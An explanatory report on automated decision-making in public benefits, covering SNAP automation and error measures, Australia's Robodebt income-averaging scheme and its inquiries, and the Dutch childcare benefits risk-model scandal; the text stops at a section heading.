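# Automated decisions in public benefits: irreversible harm to claimants and the value of human sign-off

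## How benefits are decided and where automation enters

Public benefits are payments or services that governments provide to people who meet legal conditions, such as having a low income, being unemployed, having a disability or caring for young children. An agency must decide who qualifies, pay the right amount, track changes in people's circumstances and recover overpayments. Clerks once did all of this by hand. Software has long done the arithmetic, and agencies now also use it to flag suspicious files, propose debts and, in a few settings, send a notice ending a benefit before any official has looked at the case.

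According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a British minister told Parliament that the benefits department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. American states are also automating. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) attributes part of the push to a 2025 federal budget law and reports advocates' complaint that there is little evidence of safeguards.

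Most of the examples below come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance scheme, which states run under detailed federal rules. Claims in other programmes go through much the same stages, though the details differ.

### One claim from start to finish

A claimant is anyone who applies for or receives a benefit. Suppose a shop worker with two children and irregular hours applies for SNAP. The worker fills in a form, attends an interview and submits pay slips and rent receipts. The agency then makes a determination, which is its formal decision on eligibility or amount. Later determinations may concern an overpayment or fraud. Federal law reserves the interview and the final eligibility decision for merit-system staff, meaning public employees hired under civil-service rules, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Staff Questions and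 Answers Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. The agency then sends the claimant a letter with the result and its legal basis. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes, in discussing California, that this letter is often the only visible account of how the agency applied the rules.

The household then receives monthly payments. It files periodic reports on its circumstances and has to qualify again at the end of a fixed certification period. Either step can raise, lower or end the benefit, but the agency must normally give notice and the chance of a hearing before cutting the benefit partway through the period.

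Some months later the agency may allege an overpayment, meaning that the household received more in benefits than the rules allow. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sorts overpayments by cause into intentional violations, honest household errors and agency errors. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that states must try to recover the money whatever the cause, and that every adult who belonged to the household at the time owes it.

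Clawback is the recovery of an alleged overpayment. According to the federal payment-accuracy page *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, states mostly do this by reducing the monthly benefit or through federal debt collection such as the Treasury Offset Program, which intercepts payments like tax refunds. The deduction for an honest household error is 10 percent of the monthly benefit or $10, whichever is greater, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. For an intentional violation, it rises to 20 percent. A household receiving $300 a month therefore loses $30 a month if the agency considers the error honest, or $60 if it considers it intentional.

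The claimant can appeal at several of these stages by asking for a hearing. Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Notice of adverse action*, someone who appeals a cut before the deadline can keep the old benefit while waiting, but has to repay it if the appeal fails. This is risky for a family with no savings, even if the cut was wrong, because they could still lose the appeal.

### Four places for software

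Automation enters most obviously in eligibility decisions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's memo to state agencies, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), describes several bots already in use. Georgia's bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a civil servant then reviews and certifies each case. Illinois's bot processes a periodic report on its own if the household reports no change, and passes any other report to a worker. Texas compares its case files with death records. If the match is perfect and the household has only one person, the bot updates the case and triggers a notice of adverse action, so the first person to check the match may be the claimant who receives the notice.

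Software can also select which cases staff check. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, in Newsweek, reports that Michigan runs a tool over SNAP cases before approval to look for inconsistencies, and that Nevada scores its caseload for likely errors. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model helped choose which families officials examined. Selection doesn't directly take money from anyone, but it determines who has to find old pay slips and who waits.

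The third place automation enters is the calculation of debts, where a shortcut such as income averaging can do great damage. Income averaging spreads earnings evenly over a long period. Someone who earned $12,000 in four months of work and nothing in the other eight months of the year is treated as having earned $1,000 every month, including the months without work in which they properly claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts on this basis.

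Collection is the last stage, and software can carry out the deductions every month. Under the eCFR rule, a state that has already notified a household of a debt does not have to send a new notice of adverse action when it begins deducting. An undetected calculation error can therefore reduce a household's grocery budget without anyone making a further decision. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, showed how widely automated errors can affect claimants when it wrongly accused some 40,000 people of fraud.

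### What the systems take in and put out

| Type of system | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Structured entries such as wages, dates and household size | An amount, a yes or no, or a completed form; identical entries give identical results |
| Data matching | Two bodies' records on what should be the same person | A match or a discrepancy |
| Risk score | Features of the current case, weighed by a model fitted to past cases | An estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong or fraudulent |
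| Language model | Free text and documents, including pay slips, case notes and policy manuals | Text, such as a summary or a flag; for an agent, also actions in the case system |

Even systems that apply fixed rules, the simplest type, can go badly wrong. *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (Gules-Guctas) analysed 71 US court dockets and traced unlawful results to flawed data, poor design choices and built-in limits that corrupted the translation of statutes into code. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) includes fixed-rule systems, which some people would not call AI, because their failures look the same to claimants as those of more complex systems. The failures are large in scale, their causes are obscure, and the decisions are hard to contest.

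A discrepancy found through data matching is a reason to investigate, and agencies get into trouble when they treat it as conclusive. Two records can disagree because they cover different periods or belong to different people.

Risk scores are even less specific. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a model whose inputs include household size, income, deductions, shelter costs and the time since the household's last approval. The model estimates the probability that the benefit is off by more than the official tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024. The output ranks cases but does not locate the error, and a case near the top may contain none.

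The same paper simulates a language model that would read the whole file and flag, for example, a wage on a pay slip that differs from the wage a caseworker typed. That gives a reviewer something specific to check. The model would miss income from a job the claimant never disclosed, because nothing in the documents points to it. If an agency lets such a model update records or send letters, the model becomes an agent, and a misreading can lead to action against a claimant instead of just a bad suggestion.

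However, a system's technical type only partly determines how it affects people. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares MiDAS with a Los Angeles County model that predicts homelessness so that staff can offer help. A false alarm in Los Angeles means the county gives some assistance to a person who would have managed anyway, while a false alarm from MiDAS in Michigan harmed the claimant. Dedyaev argues that the choice of who bears the harm from errors determines whether a system works as support or as control.

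### Sign-off, later review and appeal

Pre-action sign-off means that a named official approves an automated proposal before it takes effect. After-the-fact review means re-examining decisions already in force. In SNAP's quality-control system, for example, state auditors draw a random sample each month of households receiving benefits, reopen their files and interview people again. This gives a good estimate of the state's error rate but does not correct the decisions for most wrongly treated households. An appeal can correct the decision for a particular household, but only if someone there reads the letter, understands it and has the energy to object.

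When an official must sign before a benefit can start, the claimant goes without money during the delay, but when an official must sign before a benefit can stop, payments continue in the meantime. Chohlas-Wood studies checks made before SNAP benefits go out, and acknowledges that they could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. Evidence about sign-off on payments therefore applies only partly to sign-off on terminations, debts and fraud findings.

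A signature also doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case. Meaningful review requires a reviewer with the time, information and authority to reach a different result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban set similar conditions and warn of automation bias, the habit of following machine advice despite evidence that it is wrong. They describe a range of arrangements, from a person simply accepting or rejecting the machine's recommendation to a person using the output as one tool among several, and concede that research has not shown which works best for benefits. Chohlas-Wood cites one state's trial in which experienced caseworkers took under five minutes per case to check only income. That may be enough time to compare a pay slip with a number on a screen, but it seems too little for a finding of fraud.

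According to Blake, Michigan officials insist that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision, but the state has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly. Specialists can be formally responsible whether they correct the tool daily or never. The override rate, the share of machine proposals that reviewers change, would help distinguish these cases, though a low rate could also mean that the proposals were good.

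In May 2026 the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states that it was reviewing the existing legal requirement that a civil servant make the decision, and invited proposals to test other staff in certification work (*Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers*, 2026). Using other staff would change who signs the decision, but a person would still sign it.

### Irreversible harm

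Irreversible harm is damage that an agency cannot undo by correcting its decision and paying the arrears. It can follow from decisions that are legally reversible. An agency can reverse a wrongful termination of benefits in a day, but that does not undo the eviction, missed treatment, bankruptcy or death that followed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's examples include ruined credit, lost independence, worsened health and preventable death.

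A household that wrongly loses benefits may not get all the money back. Under the eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits*, a SNAP agency normally restores no more than twelve months of benefits, and first deducts any unpaid overpayment debt. If a state wrongly cuts off a household entitled to $300 a month, and the household requests restoration only after eighteen months, it has lost $5,400 and can recover at most $3,600. If it also owes $1,000 from an old overpayment, it receives $2,600. It gets nothing for any month in which the file does not show eligibility and the household cannot prove it. Restoration also doesn't cover late-rent fees or loan interest that the household incurred because of the lost benefits.

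### Two kinds of error, counted separately

When the government overpays benefits, the treasury bears the cost at first, but agencies later shift much of it to claimants by demanding repayment. In fiscal 2021 alone, states set up debts of more than $352 million for recipients' errors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program: Errors and Fraud*. A wrongful denial immediately deprives an eligible person of benefits, and that loss doesn't appear in any public account.

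The main official measure of SNAP payment accuracy is the payment error rate, which is the dollars overpaid plus the dollars underpaid, divided by the benefits issued. USDA (2026) put the rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Under the 2025 budget law, states with a rate of 6 percent or higher will have to fund 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state above that threshold that issues $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million a year.

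But the payment error rate is based on a sample of only households that receive benefits. If a state pays a family $100 when the rules give it $300, the $200 shortfall counts as an error, but if the state turns the same family away, the rate doesn't include the mistake. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, certain procedural faults have also made the whole benefit count as overpaid since 2022, even where an eligible household received the correct amount.

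Wrongful denials and terminations are counted in a different measure, the case and procedural error rate. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national rate of 43.81 percent for fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. The rate also includes procedural faults, such as a defective notice to someone who really was ineligible, so it does not show what share of denials were wrong.

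The new cost-sharing depends on the payment error rate alone. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports the ACLU's concern that this rewards states for wrongful denials. By the arithmetic above, the incentive exists, but that doesn't show whether states have acted on it. Nevada says that its risk scores have caused no erroneous denials or delays, but the payment error rate doesn't count these, and the agency's own assurance is weak evidence.

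### The question about the signature

Human sign-off before an agency acts could protect the claimant, and it could also protect the agency by making a person answerable for what the software proposed. How much it protects each may differ between a renewal and a fraud finding.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's prediction, the decision people make with it, and the outcome for the person affected. The available evidence tends to cover one of these stages at a time. Tests of language models and other tools measure the output, while experiments on reviewers and audits of running systems show what people do with it. Statistical studies estimate how losing a benefit affects health, income or housing, usually without separating cases where a computer was involved. Official inquiries follow a single scheme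 through every stage, but governments commission them after disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often things go wrong. Agencies can count the wrong decisions in one batch of cases by reviewing it again, and court rulings establish what was unlawful for the claimants who managed to sue.

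## The Robodebt inquiry in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated income averaging to demand repayment of benefits from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, the office that pays most of the country's benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. After court cases forced an end to the averaging, a new government set up a royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023. Findings of corruption and a second round of compensation followed in 2026.

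### From a year's pay to a debt

Centrelink calculates Australian working-age benefits every two weeks. Claimants report what they earned in each fortnight, and Centrelink pays them less for that fortnight if they earned more than a set amount. The tax office gets its figures from employers, who report a total for a period of employment and may give that period as the whole financial year.

The department compared the two sets of records by computer. Where they disagreed, it wrote to the claimant, who had to explain the difference online. If the claimant did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit using the averaged income and recorded any excess as a debt, according to the Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.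 Some claimants confirmed the total because it was what they had earned that year, but nobody had warned them that the system would average it.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13, earning nothing. The worker reports this correctly and receives the full benefit. The employer reports A$19,500 for the year. Under a simplified income test, Centrelink ignores the first A$150 of fortnightly earnings and takes 50 cents off the benefit for every dollar above that. The system then calculates:

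- averaged income: A$19,500 ÷ 26 = A$750 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: 50 per cent of (A$750 − A$150) = A$300 a fortnight
- debt: 13 × A$300 = A$3,900

The worker owes nothing. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$4,290. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have put all the wages in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied from week to week while they were claiming.

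Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, was in much the same position as the warehouse worker. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. An article in The Conversation describes her case; it is by a researcher who analysed departmental data for the Commission. Among claimants with any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments earned a stable amount through the financial year, compared with around 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of those with variable incomes had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by over A$200. Averaging over a year would therefore give the wrong fortnightly income for almost everyone who worked. These figures don't show what share of the debts were wrong, because some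 claimants had under-reported their earnings.

### What staff had checked before

The department matched its data with the tax office's before Robodebt. Each year, compliance officers picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant to check for a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. Officers did sometimes average income, but LSJ, the journal of an Australian law society, quotes the Commission's finding that this happened "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient".

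Robodebt removed most of the work staff had done to review files. The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and officers had instructions to send people to the website. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year and was perhaps more than staff could have checked individually.

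Claimants now had to find evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Other claimants had moved and never saw the letter. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that most cases would end in an averaged debt. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people by late January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had been through it.

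Human involvement alone did not prevent the scheme's errors. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a claimant did not respond. The older process had protected people because an officer had to look for evidence of their actual earnings. An official who merely approved averaged debts would have approved the warehouse worker's A$3,900, since the arithmetic is correct and nothing on the screen would have contradicted it.

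### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 based the amount of benefit on a claimant's actual income in each fortnight. Averaging income defeated the purpose of this policy, which was to support people in the weeks when they had little or no money.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the main class action over the scheme, Justice Murphy set out three conditions that together made a debt invalid. The benefit had to depend on fortnightly income. The government must have assumed, from averaged tax data alone, that the claimant earned more in a fortnight than they had reported. And it must have had no evidence of a constant wage during the period and nothing else to support the assumption. These conditions leave room for some averaging. If an employer confirms that someone earned the same salary every fortnight between two dates, dividing the total by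 the number of fortnights gives the correct fortnightly income.

The department's defence was that it averaged only when claimants had failed to provide something better. However, a claimant's silence is not evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight in 2011. Murphy considered it fundamental that a government must have a proper legal basis for a debt before it demands payment, and noted that many of the people affected were poorly placed to challenge one. Robodebt put the burden of proof on the person with the fewest records. (Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged wages to find supposed fraud.)

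The penalty had an even weaker basis. It required proof that the claimant had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, and the Commission found no sign that anyone had considered this.

### The warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that noted the department's view that the scheme would need new legislation. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that legislation was unnecessary and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal.

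By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Department of Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave that opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, but initially withheld the 2014 legal advice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts raised by the system were accurate based on the information available. Ministers relied on that report for years whenever anyone questioned the scheme's legality.

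Meanwhile, claimants were winning appeals. On 8 March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that income averaging was unlawful, according to LSJ. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each of these cases but kept averaging other claimants' income. An appeal might have led to a binding court ruling, but the department did not bring one. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so claimants could not easily find out that others with identical debts had won.

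In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

Many people with the authority to stop Robodebt reviewed it. The lawyer's opinion and the Ombudsman's report both came from human review, but they mainly protected the departments, which used them to answer critics. Tribunal members protected claimants because they examined the evidence for individual debts and could set those debts aside. But they could help only people who appealed, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation that claimants would have had to challenge.

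### Amato, Prygodicz and the refunds

Two claimants challenged the use of averaged tax data in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove the debt. The department then used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

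The government therefore settled the second case, *Amato*. On 27 November 2019, four years after the scheme started, it consented to declarations that Amato's debt was invalid. This was the scheme's main legal defeat, and it came eight days after the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

The class action, *Prygodicz*, began on the day of that announcement. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose on the repayment claim, the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. According to Murphy, the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against approximately 433,000 people, about A$4,100 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The parties settled in November 2020 for a further A$112 million, mostly to compensate people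 for the time they had been without their money.

These figures count debts that lacked a legal basis, even where the claimant had been overpaid. Some claimants later sent in payslips showing that they had been overpaid by at least as much as the department had recovered. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received no money from the settlement, largely because the department had eventually assessed their debts from payslips and bank statements. The number of people who owed nothing is unknown.

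### What compelled documents could show

When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he thought ministers and senior officials clearly should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had powers that the claimants' lawyers had lacked. According to its report, it issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. It also heard 115 witnesses, and used all this evidence to reconstruct who had received which advice and when officials had removed the references to averaging. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism,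 neither fair nor legal".

Many of the documents had not been available to the claimants in 2021. They became the basis for a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) thought the case for misfeasance was especially strong from 2017 onwards. The government settled again, so no court has decided the claim.

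Written records are weaker evidence of what someone was thinking. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he completely rejected, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt*. The Commission referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The news agency AAP's *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that this decision was reversed after the anti-corruption commission's inspector found misconduct by its head.

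In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The watchdog cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during the investigation, and there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Attorney-General then told parliament that all investigations arising from the Commission were complete, and nobody faces criminal charges.

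### The deaths

The inquiry found that at least three known suicides resulted from Robodebt and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. Two of the dead were men aged 28 and 22, whose mothers gave evidence. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister quotes the inquiry's more cautious wording about the third death, which "appears to have resulted" from a letter sent in 2017.

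In the case of an individual death, an inquiry of this kind can establish what the department sent, whether the debt was right and how officials responded when the family complained. According to AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, told one of the mothers in a letter that the department had handled her son's case appropriately. The Commission found the letter misleading. It also found that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had identified the scheme as a factor, and that he did not order a comprehensive review. The scheme ran for more than two years after July 2017.

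The Commission could not say how many people died because of Robodebt. Near the end of the hearings, its senior counsel said it had not yet received evidence on the number of suicides linked to the scheme and would try to assess whether departmental data could provide a figure, according to the Shepparton News. Even a complete list of people who died after receiving a letter would not show how many deaths the scheme caused, since some of them might have died anyway. A researcher would need to compare the death rate of people who received letters with that of similar claimants who did not. The department's files would also omit deaths it never learned of. Three is best read as the number of cases the inquiry could identify, not as an estimate of the total.

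### Compensation in 2026

In 2017, Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave and had already agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). A refund years later cannot provide the care her daughter needed at the time.

The settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 is meant to compensate people for losses of this kind. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation, on top of the A$112 million from 2021. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving harm. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible for these payments can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric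 illness.

The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote of "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the debts, which suggests more than the three the Commission identified, though he gave no number. He also thought no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

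Claimants must again act for themselves, by registering and in some cases providing evidence. About 116,000 people had registered, far fewer than the 433,000 with averaged debts. One objector pointed out that the 2021 settlement had required no registration and that vulnerable people might not realise they now had to register. Another argued that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor at the time, and so had no medical records to prove their illness. Beach nevertheless found the scheme fair, partly because the fixed payments require little or no evidence. He expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual assessments by July 2028.

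Compensation can also count as income and reduce the benefits of people who still receive them. The government therefore planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The scheme began as part of a budget package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

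### Reform, and another unlawful system

The Commission made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Agencies would have to explain their automation in plain language, provide a clear route to review and open their business rules to independent experts. The Commission also recommended publishing significant tribunal rulings and generally pausing recovery while a claimant disputes a debt. It did not recommend that an official approve each automated debt.

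Reform of the general law has been slow. The government promised a framework for automated decisions, but the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026 (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

By then another system had shown that a legal requirement for human judgement does not guarantee that anyone exercises it. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed claimants who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. The law originally required officials to cut or cancel payments for persistent failures. A 2022 law instead required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first, according to Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. But the agencies did not update the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically, according to iTnews' *Job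 seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

The cancellations lasted from April 2022 to July 2024, overlapping with the Commission's hearings and continuing for a year after its report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found them unlawful and their likely effect on claimants "profound, if not catastrophic". Reports give the number of people affected as either 964 or 1,009. The Ombudsman's full report mentions 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under a separate section of the law, which matches the difference.

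That number is tiny compared with Robodebt's, but the harm came faster. A disputed debt may take months to reduce someone's bank balance, whereas a cancelled payment is missing on the next payday. Some of these claimants might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. The Ombudsman found that no official had, so nobody can say how many would have kept their income.

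When the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations in August 2025, it still had not set up the Digital Protections Framework that the 2022 law required. The Ombudsman published a second report in December, which also examined how the department was making amends. In *Vague and incoherent*, its account of that report, the advocacy group Antipoverty Centre said that the process was burdensome and neither fair nor reasonable, and that compensation should cover stress and trauma as well as the missing payments. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

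## The inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's designers removed most of the staff who had once checked files, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials at the tax authority examined the applications that a risk model flagged, decided which parents to treat as fraudsters and handled the parents' objections. The authority still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

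The main account of the policy is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag. This parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. The cabinet resigned a month after the report appeared.

### Paid first, settled later

The Netherlands introduced the childcare benefit in 2005 to cover part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. A low-income household could get up to 96 per cent of its costs back, and a high-income household 33.3 per cent. Parents had to pay the rest themselves, an amount known in the rules as their own contribution. The tax authority's benefits division paid the money in advance and calculated the final entitlement later.

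Until 2011 the division's computer system was so inadequate that staff checked applications only after payment, sometimes five years later. By then most parents had spent the whole benefit on childcare. If staff found a defect, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay their full share of the childcare costs, the division set the whole year's benefit to zero and demanded all of it back.

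Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The parent receives €10,800 and owes the provider the other €1,200, but pays only €900 of it. The debt depends on the method of recovery:

- all or nothing: the parent repays €10,800
- in proportion to the costs actually paid: 90 per cent of €11,700 is €10,530, so the parent repays €270

The first debt is 40 times the second, although the gap is €300 in both cases. Poorer parents received larger benefits, so they generally faced larger debts.

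The committee established that no statute required the all-or-nothing method. In 2009 the division asked the state's lawyer whether it could set the benefit to zero when a parent had not paid their own contribution. He advised that the division could lower the benefit after assessing each case, and saw room for a proportionate award. He called the strict method merely arguable. The division chose it anyway because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and then sought confirmation in court.

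The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld full recovery in December 2012. It later accepted full recovery for administrative defects as well. The state secretary for finance had wanted the parents in one group case to pay only the missing contribution, but he dropped the idea after the 2012 ruling, when his officials told him that the law required full recovery. The court abandoned this case law on 23 October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate recovery that December.

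Parliament could have prevented some of this at the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that a division making so many payments had to work like a machine. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

### The risk classification model

In spring 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Ministers promised more checks before payment, which a newer computer system made possible on a large scale. That year the tax authority adopted the risk classification model, which gave each childcare benefit application or renewal a risk score.

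The authority had developed the model by comparing past applications it had classed as correct with others it had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen weighted indicators. An application received points for each indicator whose criteria it met, according to that indicator's weight, and the total was its risk score. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model was also self-learning, meaning it adjusted to new examples without a programmer rewriting it. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to civil servants.

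One of the model's indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher. Even an indicator with a modest weight can decide whether staff examine an application near the cut-off. In a hypothetical case, staff examine every application that scores above 80, and two parents submit applications that are identical except for citizenship and score 74 before it is counted. If lacking Dutch citizenship adds 10 points, the foreign parent's application scores 84 and is selected for examination, while the Dutch parent's is approved automatically.

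The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this processing was improper and discriminatory, and that it had lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean that nationality was a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because the indicator changed the scores of people who were not Dutch citizens, even though it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. An agency may need to know someone's nationality or residence status to decide whether they are eligible, but estimating how likely they are to have made a mistake is a different use of that information.

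The model predicted whether an application was inaccurate, which covers much more than fraud. A parent who mistakenly reports the wrong hours and a gang that uses false addresses both submit inaccurate applications. The tax authority described the model as a supervision tool. But the civil servant who received a high-scoring file could ask the parent for more evidence and had the power to label the file fraudulent, without being told why the score was high. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

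Families also lost money before that official had decided whether the parent had done wrong. According to Amnesty, the authority suspended payments as soon as it selected a parent. The score alone was therefore enough to stop the benefit.

### Investigations of whole groups

Many families came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. In summer 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch intermediaries who organised large-scale fraud. Its targets included childcare centres and childminding agencies. When the team suspected a provider, the benefits division could stop payments to all parents who used it, sometimes mid-year, before anyone had investigated them individually.

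The social affairs ministry had a related project to drive bad childminding agencies out of the market. One method was to cut off an agency's income by stopping the benefits of parents whose paperwork had defects. The proposal called these parents "fraudulent parents", while noting that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets.

Senior tax officials knew that group investigations would affect innocent people. They referred to an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were at fault and 20 per cent were not. By that ratio, stopping payments to 300 families would mean stopping payments to 60 innocent ones. The committee found no figures to support the ratio. In 2015 the officials added raising this "dilemma" with politicians to their action list. The item stayed there for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of what had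 happened.

The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a provider that had not committed fraud. The team itself concluded this after consulting the fiscal police and prosecutors, but the division pursued the parents anyway. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported that 232 families in the case had been treated disproportionately harshly. Five months earlier, the division's own legal coordinator had pointed out its mistakes and recommended compensation, but its managers did not follow the advice.

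Officials also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

### The label that closed off payment plans

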